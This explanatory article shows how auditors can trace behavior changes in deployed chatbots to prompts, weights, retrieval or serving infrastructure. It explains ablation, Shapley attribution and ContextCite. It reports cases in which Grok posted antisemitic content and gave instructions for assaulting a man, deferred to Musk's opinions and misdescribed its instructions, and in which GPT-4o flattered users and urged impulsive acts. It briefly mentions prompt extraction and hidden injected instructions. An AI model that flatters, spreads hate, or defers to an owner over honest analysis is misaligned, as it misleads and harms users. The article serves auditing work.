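# Diagnosing What Changed Between Two Versions of a Deployed Chatbot

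## What a deployed chatbot is made of and what it takes to find a cause

A deployed chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model together with the software through which a company offers it to the public. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Companies change both the model and the software often, and after a change the chatbot may answer the same questions differently, for example with more flattery or more errors. Users see the new behavior but seldom its cause. xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved three times in 2025 after changes to its written instructions, and in the same year Anthropic's Claude gave poor answers for weeks because of bugs in the infrastructure that runs it. The two cases look much alike to a user, who sees that the chatbot has recently become worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin,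 Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites both as reasons to monitor such systems.

Diagnosing a change in a chatbot means establishing that its behavior changed, describing how, and tracing the difference to a part of the system. The auditor is anyone who attempts this, whether an employee of the company, a regulator or a curious customer. An auditor first needs to know what the parts are.

### From message to reply

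When a user types "Is my business plan any good?", the question goes first to the harness, the product code around the model that assembles its context, calls tools and sets defaults. The harness puts the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator, before the question. Users usually don't see these instructions, which might include one to use an encouraging tone. The harness may then add memory (notes or passages from the same user's earlier chats) and the results of retrieval, which means fetching documents, search results or posts and adding them to what the model reads. In some products, a router then selects which of several models receives all this text. The user's six words may be a tiny share of it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a survey of system prompts, includes one for Anthropic's agent product Cowork that runs to 34,900 words.

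The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a language model, then turn the assembled text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The sampling settings, such as temperature and top-k, are the rules for picking one token from these probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The serving stack is the hardware, compilers, routing and software that run the model for users. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a different graphics chip, a compiler optimization or a misrouted request can also change the output.

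Because sampling involves chance, the same question can get a different reply each time, so an accurate description of a chatbot has to be a probability distribution. Write *y* for the reply and *x* for the user's message with the conversation so far. Then

*y* ~ P(*y* | *x*, *s*, *m*, *r*; θ, τ, κ, *h*)

The reply is sampled from a distribution that depends on the message *x*, the system prompt *s*, the memory *m* and the retrieved material *r*, as well as the weights θ, the sampling settings τ, the serving stack κ and the rest of the harness *h*, including its defaults and its choice of model. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it, so a small difference early in a reply carries into everything that follows.

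### What can change under one name

A model's name does not identify all seven of these components. Companies make new weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further with examples or rewards. They also keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at one point in its training. A new checkpoint does not always get a new name. System prompts and default settings have no public names that would change when they are updated.

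OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three kinds of change to GPT-5.2 within about a month in early 2026. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering. It did this deliberately for two settings and accidentally for a third, "Extended", which it restored on February 4. On January 22, it rewrote the personality section of GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt. On February 10, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. OpenAI did not specify in that entry which component it had changed, but new weights are the most likely explanation because the update reached the API as well as the app. Someone who compared "GPT-5.2" on January 9 and February 11 could have encountered any of these changes, depending on which variant answered.

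OpenAI offers developers who use its API snapshots, which lock in one version of a model so that its behavior stays the same. But it also runs an endpoint (one address at which a provider serves one named model) under the alias chat-latest, and its *Changelog* shows that it pointed the alias to newer models in August and again in October 2026. A model's behavior can also change under a more specific name. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

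The rest of the system is even less fixed. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* pages, the company periodically updates the prompt of its Claude apps, and some models have several dated prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* compared 12 dated official prompts for Claude Sonnet models and found that each step from one prompt to the next added or removed 1,319 words on average. Net growth was only 362 words, so much of the editing was replacement. Leaked copies of Claude prompts over a similar span showed more than ten times that turnover, which the paper attributes to the unreliability of the leaks. An auditor who works from leaks can therefore report changes that never happened.

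Memory and the harness can also change without a new model name. OpenAI extended personalization to free users, drawing on fewer past chats than for subscribers, according to a note later added to its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announcement. In October 2026, GPT-6 Pro gained the ability to run several agents in parallel on one task and kept its name, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A single name can also cover two sets of weights at once. In ChatGPT, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol for most paying customers and GPT-6 Luna for those on the Free and Go plans.

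### Detecting, describing and attributing

Detection means determining whether the old distribution differs from the new one. Chauvin and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same at two moments, θ₀ = θ₁, and the alternative is that they differ. A good test keeps the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed change low. Although their notation mentions only parameters, they aim to catch a change whatever its origin, and they list fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), system prompts, graphics chips and routing errors among the things that could trigger the test. A positive result therefore does not identify which component changed, and a negative result means only that the chosen questions revealed no difference large enough to detect.

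Describing a change means saying what the chatbot now does more or less often. The usual method is behavioral diffing, which compares the outputs of two versions on the same inputs. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes choosing a metric for the behavior and a threshold ε, and calling a difference a "behavioral shift" only when the metric changes by more than ε. In its example, the behavior is advising a user to call for immediate medical help when the situation warrants it, and ε is 10 percentage points. The threshold depends on the application, and a hospital might set it far lower. Detecting a change and describing one need separate standards, because with enough samples a detector will find differences that nobody would care about. The definition also leaves causes aside, since it counts a model with an added prompt as a new version, just like a retrained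 model.

Attribution means identifying which component caused the difference, and timing alone cannot establish that. If an operator edits the prompt on Monday and complaints arrive on Tuesday, the edit is only a possible cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a food-delivery company attributes failures in its customer-service agent. Investigators assign each confirmed failure to one of five categories: the model's own behavior; the prompt or written procedure; the tools, harness or router; the judge that flagged the failure; or infrastructure problems such as timeouts. Before blaming the model, they look for an error that recurs with the same context and working tools. Where feasible, they replay the case while varying the model, the prompt and the harness independently, and they use a "multi-cause or unknown" label for cases they cannot assign to a single cause. The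 company takes this care because retraining a model on failures caused by a broken tool would teach it to work around the tool. These cases are single failures, whereas a shift between versions is a difference in rates, but the reasoning behind the replay still applies.

### False alarms

Several things can look like a change between versions. The most obvious is chance, which can be checked by comparing a system with itself before comparing it with its successor. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and counted how many papers each model rated on the "accept" side. Running Claude Opus 4.6 a second time on the same papers changed its verdict on one of them, and running Gemini 3.8 Flash again changed its verdict on five. Between Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 5.5, 15 of 22 papers went from accept to reject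 and none went the other way. Chance variation of the size seen in the re-runs cannot explain that shift.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses such repeats, with 20 or 30 runs of each prompt at two temperatures. It tested one model locally and another through OpenAI's API. The local model is the better control because the experimenters could not rule out a silent update to the API model.

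A different mix of users or questions is harder to spot. A hypothetical chatbot might flatter in 5% of its replies to technical questions and 30% of its replies to personal ones. If personal questions are 20% of the traffic, the overall rate is 10%. If they grow to 60%, the rate doubles to 20%, though no component has changed. This is why Jiang and colleagues use the failure rate in live traffic only as a monitoring signal, and compare versions on a fixed set of cases. If nobody kept a fixed set, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) gives a method for dividing a change in performance among shifts in the data that reach a model.

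Companies also run different versions side by side. In an A/B test, a company serves two versions to different users at once to compare them, and OpenAI says it bases ChatGPT's default thinking times on "ongoing experiments". Staged rollouts also put users on different versions. OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to paying customers on October 7, 2026, and to Free and Go users the next day. Two people who compare replies during such a period may be using different systems, and each may conclude that the chatbot has changed.

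With a router, one person can have that experience while others don't. From its launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router to choose among a main model, a reasoning model and smaller versions of both (Fortune, 2025). The month after the launch, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test that could send sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model. According to his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, ChatGPT routes each message separately and will name the active model when asked. It would help an auditor to ask each time and log the answer.

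Changes in the auditor's own tools can also introduce errors. Many audits use a language model as a judge to score the chatbot's replies, and a new version of the judge may score the same replies differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a case in which a newer Mistral model, given the same scoring instructions as its predecessor, produced a much narrower range of scores, with a standard deviation across 48 test items of at most 0.35, compared with 0.94 before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread. An auditor who upgraded the judge in the middle of an audit would have seen the scores for good and bad replies converge and might have blamed the chatbot.

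### The component swap

The most direct way to attribute a change is a component swap, which means exchanging one component between the old and new versions while holding the others fixed. A related method, ablation, means removing one part, such as a line of a prompt, to measure its effect. With two components, each in an old and a new version, there are four combinations to test. In the following invented example, an operator has replaced both the system prompt and the weights, and the figures show the share of replies that flatter the user.

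| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 10% | 20% |
| New prompt | 15% | 45% |

The full change is 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%. The new prompt alone adds 5 points and the new weights alone add 10. The remaining 20 points come from their interaction, so they appear only when the new prompt and new weights are used together. Perhaps the new prompt asks for warmth, which the old model expressed through its tone and the new model, after fine-tuning, tends to express through praise.

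Who gets the blame for the 20 points? If the auditor swaps in the prompt first and the weights second, the prompt accounts for 5 points (10% to 15%) and the weights for 30 (15% to 45%). In the opposite order the weights account for 10 (10% to 20%) and the prompt for 25 (20% to 45%). The data are the same and the verdicts are nearly reversed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, met this difficulty in a general setting, with business and income data in mind, and warned that the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team. It averages each component's contribution over every possible order:

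φⱼ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(components before *j*, plus *j*) − *v*(components before *j*)]

Here *n* is the number of components, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *v* gives the change in the flattery rate when a given set of components is new and the rest are old. In the example, the prompt gets (5 + 25)/2 = 15 points and the weights get (30 + 10)/2 = 20. These shares add up to the total change of 35 points, and a component that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. Later work on root causes, such as *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), describes the same averaging.

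The division into 15 and 20 points is fair only by convention. With two components, the rule splits the interaction in half, and no measurement shows that half of it belongs to the prompt. An operator also can't use the shares to decide what to do. Restoring the old prompt would lower the rate from 45% to 20%, a drop of 25 points, and restoring the old weights would lower it to 15%, a drop of 30. Each drop is larger than that component's share because either step removes the whole interaction. An auditor who can fill in all four cells should publish them.

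Such interactions occur in practice. Guo ran the reviews through Anthropic's Claude Code client, then replaced the client's system prompt with a single line. The share of papers that Opus 4.6 rated as accepts fell from 82% to 57%, while none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed, leaving its share at 12%. If Anthropic had made both changes at once, Shapley's rule would attribute 12.5 points of the 70-point fall to the prompt (the average of 25 and 0) and 57.5 to the model version. However, deleting one sentence about not inflating scores raised the share by similar amounts for both versions, to 95% for Opus 4.6 and 21% for Opus 5.5.

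Guo also tried a swap within the task, having each version score critiques that the other had written. Opus 5.5 scored 17 points more leniently than the other version when it read only the critique, but 14 points more harshly when it also read the paper. A swap measures a component's effect in one setting, and that effect may reverse in another.

The number of test runs is another limit. Computing a Shapley value requires testing every combination of old and new components, and the number of combinations doubles with each component, so the seven components of the chatbot above would need 128 test runs. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that changes the components once, in causal order from upstream to downstream, and needs only about one estimate per component. However, it uses a single fixed order and doesn't show how the result would differ under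 another. Budhathoki and colleagues also require that each mechanism can change without disturbing the others and that the causal structure stays the same. A chatbot may break both conditions, for instance when a new prompt refers to a tool that the old model never learned to use, or when the update adds a memory that the old version did not have.

### What the auditor can reach

The number of swaps an auditor can run depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes access using a scale borrowed from software testing. With black-box access the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds log probabilities or similar numbers. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. Some APIs return it, but GPT-6 Astra's does not, and OpenAI doesn't allow a custom temperature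 for that model either. With white-box access the auditor can read and run the weights and inspect internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a text.

Casper and colleagues add to these levels "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and deployed the system. The part that helps diagnose a change is access to change logs, dated system prompts, and logs of what the harness retrieved.

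In their view, black-box access prevents an auditor from studying components separately. The auditor cannot tell, for example, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter on its output. This is usually true, but Guo swapped both the prompt and the model without access to any weights, because Anthropic was serving the old and new versions under separate names and its client let the user replace the system prompt. Once a provider withdraws the old version, an outsider can no longer run the swap and can compare the new version only with replies saved earlier.

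White-box access does not include everything that lower levels of access provide. The weights contain neither the system prompt nor the search results, and an auditor who receives a checkpoint has to trust that it is the deployed one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, since queries give evidence about the specific system under audit. The auditor must also query the right product. Anthropic's updates to its app prompt do not apply to the API, so tests through the API would miss them.

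Records can fill these gaps only as far as companies keep and share them. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats, including all chats with web search on. Retrieved material is even harder to recover because search results and posts can change by the hour. Unless the company logged what the harness fetched, nobody can reconstruct the input that led to a particular reply.

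## Grok in July 2025 and changes in instructions and retrieval

On X, Elon Musk's social network, anyone can ask xAI's chatbot Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post. The bot reads earlier posts in the thread and replies there publicly. Grok also has a private chat tab, where there is no thread to read. In July 2025 the public bot began posting antisemitic messages. The same week, users found that a new model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. xAI traced the antisemitic posts to instructions. The cause of the second behavior is harder to identify, because the model's training, its prompt and its search results could all have shaped the answers.

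### The July 7 update

xAI explained the first incident in a thread on X, which *Groks instructies*, an unofficial web page, reproduces. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, which in the terms used here is part of the harness. The update had an unintended effect. It appended eleven deprecated (that is, retired) instructions to what the model read. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others told the bot to mention related news, to joke when appropriate and to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority.

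*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) collected some of the posts that followed. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme leftist activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". Members of Congress wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reported that it also gave users instructions for breaking into a named man's house and assaulting him. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM on July 8, sixteen hours after the update.

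### Finding the responsible lines

xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. To find the wording at fault they "conducted multiple ablations and experiments", according to the statement as quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Anthropic later used ablation on the prompt of its coding product. In its simplest form, the auditor collects inputs that triggered the fault, runs them many times with the full prompt, then deletes one line and runs them again. If *q*(*S*) is the share of unacceptable replies when the prompt contains the set of lines *S*, the effect of line *i* is

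Δᵢ = *q*(*S*) − *q*(*S* without *i*)

For eleven lines this takes twelve conditions, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion.

xAI blamed three of the eleven lines. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and to reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. The instruction about tone made it follow earlier posts when it should have refused.

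The posts mattered because the harm came from the prompt and the thread together. An instruction to match the tone of a thread does no harm under a post about gardening, but under a string of antisemitic jokes it amounts to an instruction to write another one. An auditor who tested the eleven lines on neutral questions might therefore have measured almost no effect from any of them. After deleting the appended instructions, xAI checked its repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and running the bot on them again.

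Removing one line at a time can miss a line's effect when another line masks it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example, an arithmetic puzzle about assembling a jigsaw. The prompt included an instruction to convert the units of the answer and another to report a smaller value than the one calculated. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 in all five samples. Removing the "smaller value" instruction changed none of the answers, so by the formula above it had no effect. Removing the unit conversion instead changed all five. Four samples then gave 60, and one followed the "smaller value" instruction and gave 30.

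If two lines each cause the same fault, deleting only one of them will not remove it. The usual remedy is to also start from the clean prompt and add one suspect line at a time. Deleting a line shows whether it is necessary for the fault, and adding it shows whether it is sufficient. Testing every combination would settle the matter, but eleven lines have 2,048 combinations. xAI's statement gives no rates or sample sizes, so it leaves open whether each of the three lines was harmful alone or whether the harm required all three together.

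### Was the model at fault?

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the bad instructions were "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that the weights did not change on July 7, for which the evidence is fairly good, or that the weights contributed nothing to the result, which is probably false.

xAI said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary written while Grok 4 was still a few hours from release, likewise passed on reports that the private Grok was behaving normally. If both products ran the same weights, this is a natural component swap of the harness. Outsiders could not confirm that the weights were the same, however, and people in the private tab were not bringing hostile threads with them. The screenshots were also a poor sample. Zvi noted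 that users had selected the worst examples and that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions.

As for the second claim, Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a trait of the model. Another model given the same eleven lines might not have praised Hitler. The word "deprecated" also suggests that xAI had used the lines before. If it had used them without such results, something else about the system must have changed in the meantime, perhaps the weights or the rest of the prompt. An edit to instructions can trigger a failure whose severity depends on the weights.

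Zvi recorded three competing explanations that outsiders offered before xAI gave its own. One user saw no change in the published prompts and suspected the retrieval system. Others pointed to edits in the prompt, either a line about political incorrectness or a larger revision that had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results. Zvi thought the line alone could not explain the change and treated fine-tuning as the "baseline presumption". The Grok account called the posts an error from "an earlier model iteration", then published a statement about improving the model's training, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's later explanation.

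Outsiders could read Grok's prompts because of earlier incidents. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered the instruction by asking Grok for its reasoning, and xAI removed it. On May 14, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives xAI's time for the edit as 3:15 AM. xAI promised to review future changes and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

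But those published prompts led people to suspect a different cause. According to Saeedy, the GitHub logs show that on July 6 xAI added a line saying that responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and removed it on the night of July 8. The timing fits almost perfectly, and an article carried by CBS News named this line as a likely key factor. xAI never blamed it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line xAI did blame, about offending the politically correct, doesn't appear anywhere in the published history. He called xAI's manual way of publishing its prompts inadequate.

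The records allow a few checks on xAI's account. The appended sentences about being "extremely skeptical" match sentences in the prompt that xAI had published on May 16. They had been in use for some weeks without a MechaHitler incident, which is consistent with their absence from xAI's list of causes. The suspect line from July 6 also soon returned in a revised form. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a later prompt that again permits politically incorrect claims, now if they have "empirical evidence" behind them. A company whose tests had shown that line to be at fault would be unlikely to restore it within days, which is circumstantial evidence for xAI's account.

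But the appended instructions can't explain everything. Zvi's commentary begins with partisan answers that Grok gave after Musk announced on July 4 that it had "improved". Any that appeared before 11 PM on July 7 must have had another cause, and the published rewrite of July 6 is an obvious candidate for some of them.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters at *The New York Times* tested the published prompts. They put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, each time placing one of xAI's dated system prompts in front. Outsiders can do this kind of prompt swap with only black-box access and the old prompts. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly about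 government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

The experiment shows that edits to the prompt were enough to shift Grok's politics. It doesn't test what happened on July 8, because the published prompts lacked the lines xAI blamed and the questionnaire didn't place Grok in a hostile thread. Once xAI had listed the eleven lines, anyone could have added them to an API prompt. But to repeat xAI's ablation properly, an outsider would also need the weights that served the bot that week, the exact place where the code inserted the lines, and the original threads, some of which X users or xAI have since deleted. The members of Congress asked in their letter whether xAI's tests before the update had shown any sign of antisemitism, which only xAI could answer.

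### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI introduced Grok 4 on the evening of July 9. The data scientist Jeremy Howard soon asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. His video, as described in Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, shows the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", then references to 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and finally the answer "Israel". Of these 64 citations, 54 concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

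Willison's *Grok* (2025) reports that he got the same behavior on his first attempt. The product displayed its searches and its reasoning trace (text the model generates before its answer). One search covered only posts from Musk's X account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The reason given in the trace was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The behavior varied, though. When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table, ignoring the request for one word. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) mentions, as a contrast, that a question about the best type of mango led to no search for Musk.

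The record of a search is strong evidence because it shows something the system did. A model's statements about its own reasons or instructions are weaker evidence. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok consulted Musk's posts and then denied having instructions to do so. The denial was consistent with the published prompt, but the denial alone would not have established that Grok had no such instructions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures how accurately a model reports what it relied on. The model answers a question using supplied documents and then lists those it relied on, and the experimenters compare the list with each document's measured influence on the answer. Leaving out a document that had influence is an "omission", and listing one that had none is a "false attribution".

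Retrieval, the prompt and training each explain part of what Grok 4 did. Retrieval can explain how Musk's views got into the model's context, but not why Grok searched for them, since the search engine returned results that matched the query. The system prompt explains why Grok might search at all, because it included an instruction to find sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search. Willison found no mention of Musk in the prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. Searching for Musk's views also went against the prompt's instruction, because one man's posts don't represent all parties.

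The remaining possible source of the behavior is the model's weights. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so a request for its own opinion led it to look for Musk's. This fits the contrast between "do you" and "should one" questions very well. Tim Kellogg of the software company Icertis likewise thought the behavior was "baked into the core of Grok", as quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Neither explanation requires that anyone at xAI trained Grok to defer to Musk.

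xAI's own remarks point the same way. On July 13 it added a comment to the prompt saying that the behavior was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it gave nearly the same explanation as Willison, and told Grok that its responses must come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. It would be a mistake to conclude from this repair that the prompt had been the cause. A new instruction can suppress a habit that training produced, just as an old instruction can bring one out. Training is the best-supported explanation of the odd queries, but a proper test would give Grok 3 and Grok 4 the same prompt and the same search tool and compare how often each searched for Musk.

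### Testing for a retrieval cause

xAI disclosed another fault on July 15, and in this one retrieval did more of the work. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none. As Willison (2025) quotes the company, the searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'" The public bot's posts of July 8 had become search results for the next model. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases.

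Here the content of the web changed the answer. A user who asked before the meme existed would presumably have got a different one, but nobody could make that comparison because Grok 4 came out a day after the meme. In the February incident, by contrast, an instruction told Grok to ignore certain sources, and its answer about who spreads misinformation changed. The prompt caused this change by altering which sources Grok used, so an auditor who looked only at the sources would have blamed retrieval.

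Four tests help separate these possibilities. Each compares repeated runs of an old and a new version of the chatbot on the same questions.

| Test | Result | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off in both versions | The difference disappears | Retrieval carries it, through the queries or the documents |
| | The difference remains | Something else is enough to produce it |
| Give both versions the same fixed documents | The difference disappears | The versions had been reading different material |
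| | The difference remains | They respond differently even with the same material |
| Compare logged queries and sources | Same queries, different sources | The index, the ranking or the web changed |
| | Different queries | The model or its instructions changed |
| Remove documents one at a time | The answer changes | The missing document had influenced it |

An outsider can run the first two tests with black-box access if the product lets users turn search off and paste in documents. But turning search off may also change the system prompt, as it can in Anthropic's Claude apps, in which case the auditor has changed two components at once. Pasted documents arrive in the user's message, so a model may treat them differently from search results. An insider can avoid the second problem by replaying saved results through the search tool.

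The third test needs logs. Outsiders understood this fault within days mainly because Grok 4 displayed its queries and sources. They could only guess at the cause of the July 8 posts until xAI explained it. The queries in the Musk case were strange, which suggests the problem arose before the search, whereas the query in the surname case was reasonable and the problem was in the results.

Asking a chatbot to recite its system prompt can also mislead an auditor. Willison reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the more expensive version, had apparently refused to reveal its prompt, and then that another user had extracted one. He later added that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. If so, an auditor who accepted the text as Heavy's own prompt would be relying on a search result.

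### ContextCite

Removing documents one at a time takes many runs when there are many documents. It also fails when two of them contain the same information, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for identifying which parts of the context led the model to produce a particular statement. This method needs fewer runs and handles duplicates better.

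The first step is to split the context into *d* sources and keep the model's original reply *R* and the user's question *Q*. The sources can be documents, but the experiments mostly used sentences.

The second step is to draw a random list *v* with a 0 or 1 for each source and delete every source marked 0, which leaves half of them on average.

Third, the investigator computes the probability *f*(*v*) that the model would give the same reply *R* after reading the shortened context. This takes a single pass because the model only scores the old reply and doesn't write a new one. The investigator repeats this for a few dozen random lists.

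The fourth step is to convert each probability to a logit, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*)/(1 − *f*(*v*))]. Logits suit a linear model because they have no limits, unlike probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1. A long reply has a tiny probability, so its logit is almost the same as its log probability.

Fifth, fit a linear model to the results:

*g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

LASSO fits the small linear model by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|) on the model's coefficients. The penalty pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero. Each coefficient is the score of one source. A score of 2 means that including the source multiplies the odds of the reply by *e*², or about 7.

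Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sources, even in a long context, so the penalty lets the method work with few rounds of deletion. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of random deletion were enough to score 98 sentences, while deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 rounds.

Random deletion also handles duplicates. Suppose two documents contain the same false claim, and the logit of the reply is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero if documents were deleted one at a time. Under random deletion, the average logit is 4 when the first document is present and 2 when it is absent, because the second is still there half the time. Each document therefore scores 2, before the penalty shrinks the scores a little. As with the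 Shapley value, this even split is a convention.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the reply's log probability fell after removing the top-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included the model's attention weights (numbers that govern how much each token draws on the others). Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but badly on Phi. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

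That last result is close to what an investigator of the July 8 posts would have needed. One analysis could score each of the eleven lines and each earlier post in the thread as a source. But because the model is linear, it has no term for an instruction that is harmful only in combination with a certain post, and would divide that effect between the two. The method also requires the probability of a reply that the auditor supplies, so grey-box access is enough only if the API returns log probabilities for supplied text as well as for tokens the chatbot generates.

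### Later methods and a remaining problem

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that attribution requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, partly by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first, and loses some accuracy as a result. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use attention weights to predict the effects of deletions, so it doesn't have to delete anything for each new reply.

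In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) identified a problem that affects comparisons between versions. If a document contains something the model also learned in training, deleting the document barely changes the answer, so its attribution score is low. A low score can therefore mean that the document was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on models before and after fine-tuning. They argue that a faithful method should rank the same sources in the same order both times, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also tested whether the scores could identify which passages the model had seen in training, and concluded that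 they could not.

If a document scores high with the old checkpoint and low with the new one, the new model may have trained on that document, so the drop doesn't show that it relies less on its sources. The same problem arises with Grok 4. Musk's opinions are widely available online and presumably in its training data, so Grok might answer "Israel" even after an auditor deleted all his posts from the search results. Replacing the posts would be more informative than deleting them. If invented posts in which Musk took the other side changed the answer, and the same posts under a stranger's name did not, the auditor would have good evidence that Grok was basing its answer on Musk's views.

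## Two changes in ChatGPT that came from training

The evidence about Grok 4 pointed to its training, but xAI never explained what in the training was responsible. OpenAI has explained more about two faults in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter its users. From November 2025, successive GPT-5 models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced each habit to the weights and then to a reward, a score that determines which replies training makes more likely.

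### The GPT-4o update

The update reached all users on April 25, 2025, and complaints began immediately. Willison (2025) highlighted a case where ChatGPT called a deliberately absurd idea for a gift business "genius". This behavior is usually called sycophancy, which includes more than compliments. OpenAI found that the new model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

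OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal replies, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Staff often test many small adjustments to this process separately and then combine them in one model.

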